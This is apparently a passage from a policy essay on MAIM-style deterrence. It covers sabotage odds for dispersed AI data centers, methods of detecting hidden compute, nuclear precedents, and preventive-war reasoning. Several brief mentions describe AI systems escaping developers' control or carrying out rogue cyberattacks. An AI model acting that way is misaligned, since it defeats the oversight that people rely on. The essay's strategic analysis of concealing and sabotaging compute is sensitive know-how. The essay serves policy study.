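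0.8^10 + 10 × 0.2 × 0.8^9 + 45 × 0.2^2 × 0.8^8 = 0.107 + 0.268 + 0.302 ≈ 68%.

The same method gives the other rows of the table.

| Sites needed, out of ten | Chance that the attack stops the project |
|---|---|
| Any one | 11% |
| Any two | 38% |
| Any three | 68% |
| Any four | 88% |
| Any five | 97% |
| All ten | More than 99.9% |

Whether dispersal protects a project depends on the share of its sites that it needs. On average two of ten sites survive an attack, so dispersal helps a lot if the project can manage with fewer than two and hurts if it needs many more. A project that needs four of its ten sites is worse off than one at a single site. This difference grows with the number of sites. With a hundred sites, an attack stops a project that needs ten of them about 0.2% of the time, and one that needs thirty about 99% of the time.

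That share depends partly on the size of the run. A company with ten 100-megawatt sites full of current Nvidia chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days at any one of them. A run of 10^27 operations in the same time would need about 270 megawatts, and therefore three sites, even if splitting the work between them lost no efficiency. The same attack would stop the smaller run 11% of the time and the larger one 68% of the time.

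The number of sites an attacker must hit also depends on how engineers divide the work. With DiLoCo, every site has a complete copy of the model, so the surviving sites can continue training, and the attacker would have to reach every copy to erase the weights. Orion-100B instead divides the model into 16 successive stages. If each stage were at a different site, losing any one site would stop training unless the project kept spares.

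An attack that fails to stop a project may still delay it and gain the rival time. If a run was using all ten sites at full capacity and two survive, it continues at a fifth of its former speed, and the last 45 days of work take 225. That would be a serious setback for a state with a lead of only a few months. The rival would find it much harder to be confident of stopping a project that can continue on any one site. For an 80% chance, it would need a 98% chance of success at each of the ten sites. It would also have to attack ten places in the other country, which makes Mazarr's objection about "hundreds of targets" more relevant even to a threat against a single company.

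### What the sites have in common

The calculation assumes that the sites fail independently, but sites with the same owner have a lot in common. If all ten always survived or failed together, every figure in the table would be 80%. Shared weaknesses therefore make a project that could continue on one site easier to stop, and one that needs five harder to stop. If there is a 30% chance that a single failure stops all ten sites, and they otherwise fail independently, the chance of stopping a project that needs only one site rises from 11% to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.107, or about 38%.

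Such a failure could come from the power supply, since neighboring campuses may depend on the same regional grid. It could also come from the network, whose links add points of failure, as Epoch AI notes. Campuses that exchange results at every step cannot continue the shared training run if they lose contact. Sites using DiLoCo can work alone for a while, although their copies of the model drift apart.

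Software is probably the hardest to separate. The sites run the same code, and often the same employees have access to all of them. Merging the sites' copies of the model also spreads a faulty update from one site to all the others. Anyone could join the training run by Lidin and colleagues, so they tested contributions and limited the influence of unusually large ones. A company that trusts its own sites may not take these precautions. Dispersal therefore protects better against missiles than against cyberattacks.

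Attacking one site may also make the others harder to disable, because the owner can respond by tightening security at the remaining sites or moving work away from them. A saboteur could avoid this by attacking every site at once, but then can't begin with a limited warning.

### Whether large data centers will become unnecessary

Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that AI development increasingly did not require central locations. In a passage that AI Frontiers quotes, MAIM's proponents suggest that AI-assisted verification could help in the "far future," when development needs less centralization or less computing. Microsoft linked its two Fairwater sites eight months after they published that passage, so single locations were becoming less necessary much sooner than they expected.

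Companies are still building larger data centers. Epoch AI expects them to prefer single campuses for as long as they can get enough power, because one campus is simpler to run and suits future methods that might need constant communication. The developer Crusoe has designed a 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming so that it can grow to 10 gigawatts. Beyond that size, Epoch AI expects companies to divide the work among sites that each draw between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts, which would increase the number of large, conspicuous data centers.

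Companies' current preferences are weaker evidence of what they would do under threat, because they choose their layouts mainly for cost, speed and access to power. If they had to plan for sabotage, the added cost and time of dispersal would look small. By Epoch AI's figures, a dedicated network adds less than 1% to construction costs and at most 5% to training time. Even under the older estimate for DiLoCo, that training across eight sites takes 1.5 times the computing, dispersal compares well with the delay of building a bunker. The UAE has begun to divide its planned campus after Iran's attacks.

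The critics' forecast has also partly come true in another way, because the training runs behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models were too small to need a giant campus. The experiments around a final run still take an enormous amount of computing, but they are easier to divide among sites than the run itself.

American grid operators need more than 55 months to process a typical request for 200 megawatts or more, which delays new sites. This delay favors MAIM if a company has only one campus and would have to build others. A company that already owns several needs only fiber and software to link them, and Microsoft already has the fiber.

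## Hidden compute and the odds of finding it

Unlike dispersal, which gives an attacker more targets, hiding keeps a target off the attacker's list. A rival may not know that a site exists, or it may know the site well but be wrong about its use. For example, a commercial data center could spend three months training a military model between ordinary jobs. Most methods of finding unknown sites would not reveal this training, because it requires no new construction and leaves no chips unaccounted for.

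### Chips, electricity and people

A state can start by counting chips. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so analysts can estimate how many exist and subtract those with a known owner. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's data to match 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to a company. They expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Even if each of those were only as fast as an H100, together they could support about thirty simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 operations. The number of untraced chips is therefore much larger than the number needed for the smallest project a rival might worry about.

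Satellite images work well for finding large data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which image-recognition software found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that size. Smaller sites use cooling equipment much like that of hospitals and hotels. The test is a single public study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

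Electricity data could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that even 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as twenty American homes. Utilities have found hidden loads of that size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at up to 4,000 sites by Parshall's estimate. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall thinks physical inspections could find clusters that the data alone would miss, and that in many scenarios this would take about as many inspections a year as American workplace safety does (some 30,000).

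But Parshall assumes that the searcher can see the national grid's data. Such a search would help Beijing catch a Chinese company breaking the rules. It would help Washington much less if the Chinese government were running the project, because that government also controls the grid. The study also leaves out sites that generate their own power.

Money and purchases also leave traces. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) analyzes a proposed treaty that would require owners to register all but very small clusters. It estimates that secretly training a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with unregistered clusters would cost about $441 million, and that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost several billion dollars. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centers need many specialized parts besides chips, so suppliers' records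 could expose a hidden one.

People are the best source on what a site is for. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough for intelligence agencies to follow many of them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in journals. Agencies can also intercept communications, and governments can reward informants. The US securities regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

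Scher nevertheless thinks AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, because chips and data centers are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint. He also points out that AI systems may soon do most of the research, and that copies of a model are harder to detect than human researchers. This is a problem for MAIM because its main red line is fully automated research, and as a project approaches that line, it needs fewer people who might leak information, make a mistake on the phone or change their minds about the work.

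### Combining weak evidence

None of these methods is reliable alone, but several weak clues can add up to a strong case. Suppose that one in a thousand candidate sites hosts a covert project, and that a certain kind of clue is ten times as likely to turn up at a covert site as at an innocent one. Each clue of this strength multiplies the odds by ten. After three,

1/999 × 10 × 10 × 10 ≈ 1,

so the probability has risen from 0.1% to about 50%. A fourth clue raises it to 91%. The multiplication is wrong if the clues share an origin, as when three reports all trace back to one defector.

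Researchers who track nuclear arsenals already work this way with public information. Carnegie Corporation of New York describes how they piece together budget documents, treaty data and satellite images. In July 2021, one of them revealed a field of missile silos that China was building near Hami.

A government still has to decide how sure it needs to be. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests, when seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not the results of technical calculations. MAIM requires a similar judgment, but the consequences of a mistake are worse.

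### Smuggled chips

American export controls are a practical test of how well outsiders can track chips that buyers and sellers want to hide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the amount each one probably sells. Their medians are 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 80% of smuggling has been detected, and this wide range accounts for most of the uncertainty.

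ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Both figures draw on a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, so they are not independent and could share its mistakes.

Investigators can know who imported chips, how many and when, and still not know where all of them are. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had cataloged about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that the company's complicated ownership may lead back to China.

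Smuggled chips make it harder to rule out a secret AI project. Five percent of the median estimate of their number would be enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations. However, selling the chips is legal inside China, dealers advertise them online, and many are probably doing ordinary commercial work in data centers visible in satellite images.

### How large a covert project could be

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is actively hiding it, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^26 operations would take more than nine months with 10,000 H100-equivalents and a month with 100,000.

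Another estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips in data centers that both can audit. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China, if it started a year before the deal, could hold back 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. That would be about 20,000 to 280,000 of today's 20.2 million chips, but the deal is years away, and there should be far more chips by then. The group assumes that the United States enforces the plan competently, and acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert projects.

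Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. By the group's calculations, a state that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. The research-speed formula Tadepalli uses gives a result of the same order. With equally good researchers but 1.5% of the computing power, a project would move at about 15% of full speed (0.015 to the power 0.45), so a year's work would take six to seven years, or longer with fewer researchers.

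Both calculations describe a project that makes its own discoveries rather than copying a known method or stealing a finished model. The decade also depends on a treaty that restrains everyone else. In an open race, a state that hid its whole effort would fall far behind competitors with visible campuses, so it would have little reason to hide. Hiding becomes attractive when something slows the visible projects, as MAIM would if it succeeded.

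### Discovery and the length of a project

A deterrer has to find a hidden project before it finishes. If the chance of discovery is 30% each year, independent of other years, a three-year project has a 66% chance of being discovered (1 − 0.7^3), which is a serious risk. A three-month project has only a 9% chance.

| Chance of discovery per year | Found within 3 months | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
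|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 30% | 9% | 30% | 66% | 97% |
| 50% | 16% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |

The rival also needs time to confirm the discovery and respond. If that takes six months, the rival has to find a three-year project within two and a half years, and the chance of finding it in time falls from 66% to 59%. For a one-year project, it falls from 30% to 16%.

Treating the odds of detection as constant over time is a simplification. A new site is easiest to notice during construction, when trucks, workers and deliveries are hard to explain away, so it can be detected before the first chip is running. If the project uses an existing commercial data center, there is no construction to notice, and detection becomes possible only when the training run starts.

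Training runs may also be shorter in a race than under a treaty. Parshall uses a formula for the longest run worth starting, since a run that takes too long will be overtaken by a later one with better chips and methods:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I).

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending, each expressed as a natural logarithm. Under a treaty that slows them to 6%, 50% and 3%, the sum is 0.49 and T is about two years. Hardware performance per dollar now grows 1.37-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Those two terms alone add up to 1.41, which limits a run to about eight and a half months, or less if spending is growing. A rival with a 30% chance per year of discovering a run would have a 22% chance of discovering one of that length before it ended.

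A rival therefore seems likely to find a hidden project that must do years of research with few chips, but unlikely to find one that needs only a single training run. Even a modest chance of discovery might deter a cautious government from hiding a project, since it cannot know whether a rival has already found the site. Several governments with nuclear programs have faced the same uncertainty.

### Hidden nuclear sites

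In 1981, Israel attacked and destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq had declared to international inspectors. Iraq then began to enrich uranium in secret, and its program grew from a few hundred people to several thousand. Historians disagree about how much Iraq wanted a bomb before the attack. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has worked with Iraqi sources, argues that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined one.

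Iraq kept its nuclear program secret for about ten years. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear targets on their list. After the war, United Nations inspectors, helped by a defector, identified more than twenty sites. American agencies later made the opposite mistake. In October 2002 most of them judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, but investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found that the program had ended in 1991. A state that has missed one hidden program may be too quick to conclude that another exists.

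Iran had been building an enrichment plant at Natanz for about two years when an exiled opposition group exposed it in August 2002. American intelligence apparently already knew about it. Iran admitted inspectors the following February, before the main plant was operating. But it built a second plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, and Western agencies followed that project for several years. Iran reported Fordow to inspectors in September 2009, probably because it had learned that others knew, and the American, British and French leaders announced it publicly a few days later. Enrichment at Fordow began more than two years later. Iran described the site as a precaution against military attack, so the threat of attack probably helped drive the work underground.

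Syria's reactor at al-Kibar is the closest parallel to a data center whose location is known but whose purpose is not. American analysts noticed the building in satellite images in 2005 but did not recognize it as a reactor until 2007, when they saw photographs taken inside. Syria had been building it with North Korean help since about 2001. Israel destroyed it in September 2007, before it had run. Syria cleared the ruins, and nobody has shown that it started building another reactor elsewhere.

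In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites that had been publicly known for years, including Natanz and Fordow. Just before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. After the attacks, Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors, who could no longer verify where the uranium was. The bombing resumed in 2026. Whether or not Iran has built a new secret plant, the first attacks immediately reduced what outsiders could see.

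These cases support MAIM's claim that rivals can find hidden programs in time to act. Outsiders discovered Natanz, al-Kibar and Fordow before any of them had produced material for a bomb. But the sample is biased because it omits programs that nobody discovered. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before its president admitted in 1993 that they had existed. Other governments had long suspected the program but had not stopped it.

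The record is worse for deterrence. Syria and Iran both knew that Osirak had been attacked and built secret sites anyway. The danger of attack affected where and how Iran built but did not persuade it to give up. Pressure tends to drive a program further into hiding. Al-Kibar is the exception, perhaps because Syria had only one reactor and depended on foreign help to build it.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

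Chips are much harder to single out than nuclear equipment because factories produce them by the million for ordinary uses, whereas few buyers need thousands of gas centrifuges. A rival therefore learns less from intercepting a shipment of GPUs, which may be meant for a bank, than from intercepting a shipment of centrifuges.

Enrichment also leaves physical evidence. Inspectors can wipe a surface, find microscopic particles of uranium and work out how far someone enriched it, even years later. A training run gives off heat while it lasts and leaves a file when it ends. If the owner deletes the records, an inspector who arrives a month later may find the same servers doing something else.

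In some respects, though, AI is easier to find than uranium enrichment. A large centrifuge plant uses far less electricity than a frontier AI campus and can fit into a few halls. Parshall calculates that a run of 10^27 operations would keep about 20,000 H100s busy for two years and draw 32 megawatts, and finds only about fifty American industrial sites that already use enough power to make such a load inconspicuous. Hidden chips also lose value as better ones come out, while enriched uranium keeps for centuries. A state that hides chips must use them within a few years or find a way to replace them.

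The biggest difference may be time. Al-Kibar was under construction for about six years before the attack, so analysts could spend two years studying a satellite image of the building and still identify it in time. If a decisive training run takes three months, it would finish well before analysts working at that pace identified the data center.

### Whether AI will help the finders

AI could shorten that delay because it can compare satellite images, customs records and intercepted messages faster than any team of analysts. However, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND study (Burdette et al., 2026), differs from the common expectation that AI will make hiding on a battlefield nearly impossible. Among other things, it recommends that the US military use AI to support deception.

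ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* explains the study's argument that AI can not only see through deception but also plan it, by coordinating decoys, false radio traffic and troop movements to confuse the other side's sensors. The study calls such systems "fog of war machines," a phrase from a 2019 article in War on the Rocks. It also argues that combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly in every case. More computing power therefore does not guarantee an answer in time, and no amount of intelligence can extract information that the sensors never collected.

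The mathematical point is weaker than it sounds, because an NP-hard problem can still be easy in most of the cases that matter. Companies solve such problems every day when they plan deliveries. The point about missing information is stronger, and it applies directly to a data center whose purpose can't be detected from outside the building.

RAND's study is about armies, and a large data center differs from a tank in ways that make it easier to find. A tank moves and may need to stay hidden for only a few hours, while a data center stays in one place for years and needs power and cooling throughout. Analysts therefore have time to re-examine an image when a new clue arrives. A decoy tank can be cheap, but a decoy campus would need convincing construction, equipment and power lines. Spreading false information about the work inside a real campus would cost far less than building a decoy.

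AI could also make it harder to spy on laboratories. ScienceBlog reports that RAND's researchers expect AI to help programmers write code with fewer security flaws, which could eventually shift the advantage in cyberspace from attackers to defenders. Rivals would then learn less from hacking a laboratory, and automated research would leave them fewer people to recruit. They are therefore likely to get better at locating large sites but lose some of their best ways of learning what happens inside them.

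## Whether exposed sites make conflict less likely

MAIM's supporters expect the competition to be calmer if a government can find, recognize and hit a rival's decisive sites, because rushing to build superintelligence is pointless if the other side can stop it. Critics reply that a state that can protect itself only by attacking early will be tempted to do so.

### Seven conditions for nuclear deterrence

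Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with MAD on seven things that made MAD work. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them (a clear red line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding) and may lack the other three.

| Condition | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear attack | Gradual progress, with no obvious point at which to respond |
| Visibility | Defenders see the missiles coming | Outsiders may miss a project or misjudge its danger |
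| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another state's methods |
| Ability to retaliate after a first strike | Very likely to survive | Unclear |
| Success of the response | Very likely | Sabotage may fail, and owners can rebuild or move |
| Control over the weapon | Missiles do not launch themselves | Developers may lose control of an advanced AI |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know all this | Governments do not yet think this way |

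Under MAIM, building the feared system is itself an offense, whereas under MAD, states may own nuclear weapons and face retaliation only for using them. MAIM is closer to the rules on nuclear proliferation because, as Wildeford and Delaney note, a state outside the recognized nuclear powers commits an offense just by making a bomb.

Hendrycks and Khoja find most comparisons with MAD unhelpful. They say that under MAIM, a state would sabotage a project because it was dangerous, not in retaliation for an attack. They also say MAIM does not need attribution, since a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. They add that MAD itself has lasted even though events often strained its assumptions.

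MAIM can do without forces that survive a first strike, but a preemptive attack can fail as easily as a retaliatory one. Red lines and visibility matter more under MAIM than under MAD, because the attacker has to judge an unfinished project instead of missiles in flight. Attribution still matters to the victim. A government whose data center has been destroyed will want to punish someone, and it may punish the wrong state if the saboteur has hidden its role.

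### Readiness to strike first

Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. During the Cold War, each side's cities were exposed, but enough of its forces, especially submarines at sea, were not. A surprise attack would have gained nothing, so neither side had to hurry in a crisis. Under MAIM, the project that the rival fears is itself exposed. Threatening the project works only until it succeeds, so the rival has to be ready to strike first.

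The owner of an exposed project also has a reason to hurry. The Jupiter missiles that the United States placed in Turkey in the early 1960s stood above ground and were very unlikely to survive an attack, so they were useful mainly for striking first, and Moscow knew it. A developer that expects sabotage may likewise cut short its safety tests, deploy a half-tested system, or copy the weights elsewhere while it still can.

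Mazarr quotes an earlier essay in which he and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller predicted that each side would watch the other's AI work with near paranoia. They wrote that the result "could be a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

A state whose data center is destroyed could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, since the attack leaves its missiles and submarines untouched. Mueller argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND, that it is much harder to deter sabotage by threatening to sabotage the attacker's AI in return. A state that is losing the race, he writes, might be quite willing to lose its own AI systems if its opponent lost more valuable ones.

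Hendrycks and Khoja answer the hair-trigger warning the same way they answer Arnold's worries about visibility, by blaming the AI race rather than MAIM. MAIM's escalation ladders and talks about red lines are meant to make the race less volatile, but only for some years, until states can move to a kind of deterrence they can verify.

That is a fair point about the fear, but MAIM's supporters also want states to leave their data centers unhardened, which affects how attractive an attack is.

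### The closing window

Say that failing to stop a dangerous project would cost a state 100, in whatever units its leaders use. A strike costs 20, including the risk of retaliation, and there is a 0.3 chance that the project is dangerous. If a strike works with probability 0.8, then launching it now, compared with never striking, is worth

0.3 × 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 4.

The state could instead wait until it learns the truth, and strike only if the project turns out to be dangerous. If a strike would still work with probability 0.8 by then, waiting is worth

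0.3 × (0.8 × 100 − 20) = 18.

Waiting is much better, because seven times out of ten there is nothing to strike and the state saves the 20.

Now suppose the rival is about to disperse, bury or hide its chips, so that a later strike would work with probability 0.2. That strike would prevent an expected loss of 20 but also cause a loss of 20, so waiting is worth 0. Striking now is still worth 4, so the state attacks, although the project is no more dangerous than before and is probably harmless. Expecting to lose sight of a site, or the ability to hit it, can be enough to make a state attack.

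| Chance that a later strike works | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 18 | Wait |
| 0.6 | 12 | Wait |
| 0.4 | 6 | Wait |
| 0.33 | 4 | Either |
| 0.2 | 0 | Strike now |

Striking now can be the better choice even if the state is not sure that the window will close. If a later strike's probability of success will either fall to 0.2 or stay at 0.8, striking now is better once the chance that it falls exceeds 78%.

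This example partly supports the case for MAIM, because a worried state can wait if everyone expects the sites to stay exposed. It also gives MAIM's critics an argument, because a state that cannot wait attacks exposed sites whenever it thinks the project is more than 25% likely to be dangerous. If the sites were already resilient enough that a strike worked only half the time, the state would need to be more than 40% sure that the project was dangerous. If a strike worked only 20% of the time, attacking would not be worthwhile even if the state were certain. Lasting exposure and existing protection can therefore both be fairly stable, and the danger is greatest during the transition from exposure to protection.

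However, MAIM cannot keep a project vulnerable to sabotage by policy alone. If a recursion moves quickly, the project may become able to defend itself before anyone learns what it is doing, even if its data center remains in full view. Exposure is supposed to make rivals more patient, but this depends on a recursion taking months or years, the same forecast that Hendrycks and Khoja use to defend their red line.

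The attack in the example is only narrowly worthwhile. If the attacker's losses from a strike were 24 or more, launching it now would not be worthwhile, and losses from attacking a nuclear power's territory could easily be that large relative to the danger the strike was meant to prevent.

### Why states fight over future power

Fighting destroys lives and resources, so there is usually some bargain that both sides would prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argues that states sometimes fail to reach one partly because a state whose power is growing cannot commit itself to keeping the bargain once it is stronger.

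A two-period example shows the problem. A declining state would win a war today with probability 0.8 and would lose a tenth of what is at stake by fighting. War is therefore worth 0.7 per period, or 1.4 in total. The rising state could try to avoid war by conceding everything in the first period, which is worth 1. But if the declining state's chance of winning then falls to 0.1, war will be worth nothing to it in the second period, and its rival will have no reason to offer it anything. Peace is then worth at most 1, which is less than 1.4, so the declining state fights. If its chance falls only to 0.6, the rival still has to offer it 0.5 in the second period. Peace can then be worth 1.5, and the two sides can make a deal.

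Superintelligence could make this problem unusually severe. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race and consider it particularly plausible if a state will not, or cannot, credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its adversaries. Delaney finds it difficult to imagine a promise that would still bind the United States once it had a decisive advantage, because ordinary international pressure would no longer work. He mentions the idea of rules that would forbid American AI systems to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block attempts to build a successor without that safeguard, but he doubts that Washington would want to accept such tight constraints.

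Fearon does not expect AI to shift power that far. In his chapter of the RAND collection, he argues that AGI is unlikely to enable either a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defense against nuclear weapons. The defender can use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver its warheads, and the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. In that case, even a state with an enormous economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. In the example, the declining state's chance then falls to about 0.6 instead of 0.1, and peace holds.

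Mueller would add that leaders act on what they believe, so they may attack if they expect to become helpless, even though Fearon is right. He advises whoever is ahead in the race not to oversell what AGI can do, but admits that companies looking for investors have strong reasons to oversell it and that governments are heard less.

### When a rival can't see the investment

Fearon's argument explains why a state might attack a rival that is growing stronger, but not why the rival would invest in growing stronger if this brings on a war. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that the answer depends on how visible the investment is. If it is easy to see and the resulting shift in power would be large compared with the losses from a war, the threat of preventive war deters the rival from investing, and nobody has to attack. If the investment is hard to see, the rival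 may try it in secret, and a suspicious state may attack a rival that has not invested. Debs and Monteiro cite the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example of such a mistaken war.

This is probably the best theoretical support for MAIM's premise about data centers, but it also implies that seeing a campus isn't enough. The investment that shifts power has to be visible, and for AI that may be a training method or a recursion inside a building that everyone has known about for years.

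Under the theory, the expected losses from war also determine whether a state attacks. In the closing-window example, a strike on a project that is certainly dangerous prevents an expected loss of 80. If the state would lose more than that by striking, it will not strike even with perfect information, and the rival can build in the open. Something like this happened in 1963 and 1964, when American officials watched China prepare its first nuclear test. They studied attacks on the program and sounded out Moscow, and they knew the opportunity would soon pass, but they decided against attacking. China tested a bomb in October 1964. One case proves little, but here a visible program and a closing window were not sufficient for war, even against a country that did not yet have nuclear weapons.

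The state leading the AI race may also be the one that attacks. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* considers states that go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as states that want to deny them to a rival. A country that had just built the first AGI might strike a trailing rival's data centers to keep its monopoly. Exposed sites would make such a strike easier, so the mutual vulnerability that MAIM's supporters value could help the state they want to restrain.

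Estimates of the danger vary widely. Burdette and Mueller wrote a 2025 article with two others for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, titled "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't." Mueller thinks large wars between great powers will remain the easiest to deter, because the destruction they would cause is obvious. He worries more about small, deniable attacks, which seem to carry little risk but can escalate. He also notes that China's leaders might see no point in attacking if they expect to copy American advances and put them to better use.

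### What officials and players say they would do

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on what they understood AGI to be. Those who believed AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting lead wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

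That is the closing-window reasoning, and it came from participants who were given the same scenario and disagreed only about what it meant. Participants in an exercise risk nothing, so their choices are weak evidence of what a president would do. The point about procedures is more worrying, because during those procedures someone might question whether the intelligence is reliable.

Another exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series involved a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, with participants acting as the president's senior security advisers. Attribution was a key need because it would shape the international response. A government whose training run failed for unknown reasons would also have to work out whether a rival, a criminal, its own software or the AI itself was responsible, although the exercise did not involve sabotage between states.

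Formal models give more hopeful results when they include dangers that both sides share. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models several versions of the race as mathematical games. When cumulative risks such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology to others are added, the players can cooperate on nonproliferation under some conditions.

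Policy analysts now treat preventive strikes on data centers as an ordinary subject. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney could still write that such strikes were unacceptable. In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommended in *Superpowers and AGI* that Washington use an exercise to explore when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. The report's options for an extreme case include striking Chinese data centers before the system exists, though it also tells officials to weigh the risk of a general war. RAND has designed a game, Breakwater, to explore instability in the US-China AI rivalry. Hendrycks and Khoja predicted that norms would follow strategic realities in this way. But CNAS also thinks that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance and that China's AI community does not yet treat AGI as its main goal, both of which make an attack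 less urgent.

### Making an attack not worth it

MAIM's critics at RAND would rather remove the temptation to strike than build deterrence around it. Mueller's chapter sorts the available measures into three approaches: "protect and preempt," "threaten and respond," and "reassure and reward."

Protection includes air defenses, concealment, hardening and spare capacity. A state must pay for most of this before it knows whether anyone will attack, and partial protection may achieve little because the attacker can target whatever is still weak. Mueller also warns that a low chance of success deters only if the attacker would lose a lot by trying. Suppose that, in the closing-window example, trying a covert cyberattack loses the attacker 1 instead of 20. The attack is then worth trying even if it works only 5% of the time, since 0.3 × 0.05 × 100 is 1.5, which is more than 1. "Preempt" in the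 name means destroying the rival's means of attack before it can use them. Between China and the United States, that could itself start a major war.

Threats of retaliation cost less up front, especially for countries that already maintain large armed forces. They are credible against a massive attack but less credible against sabotage too small or ambiguous to justify a war. Placing the assets near civilians can make retaliation look more likely, because any strike on them would be more shocking. Delaney advises supporters of MAIM to do the opposite and build in remote places.

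Reassurance is meant to make peace more attractive. The United States might share technology, open its projects to outsiders or, as MAIM's supporters propose, deliberately leave its data centers vulnerable. Mueller doubts that the last idea is practical, because the American AI industry is large, has a lot of redundancy and belongs mostly to private companies. He also points out that reassurance conflicts with deterrence: "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure."

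Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, combines the three. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI. Washington would also gather as much intelligence as possible on foreign projects, keep investing so that it never falls far behind, and make its AI industry and wider society more resilient. Resilience matters most to him. It extends beyond data centers to power grids, cybersecurity and disaster recovery, because he expects many separate AI-related threats, often from terrorists or from systems that escape control, before any sudden bid for supremacy. He thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers either side complete dominance.

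If he is wrong about that, his plan loses much of its appeal, because a promise not to attack would be hard to keep if there were a sudden leap. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, since progress toward automated research has been gradual so far but has also been speeding up.

AGI Rideout, a strategy Frelinger and Mueller proposed in April 2026, depends less on a forecast. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, and they stress that it is not meant to win the race or slow it. The United States would protect its AI industry and develop ways to counter the weapons that a rival's AI might produce. Frelinger and Mueller model the strategy on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

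In the closing-window example, each of these ideas changes a different number.

| Change | Value of striking now |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Protection cuts the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.6 | −2 |
| Threats raise the cost of a strike from 20 to 30 | −6 |
| Reassurance cuts the chance of danger from 0.3 to 0.2 | −4 |
| Counters to AI weapons cut the loss from 100 to 60 | −5.6 |

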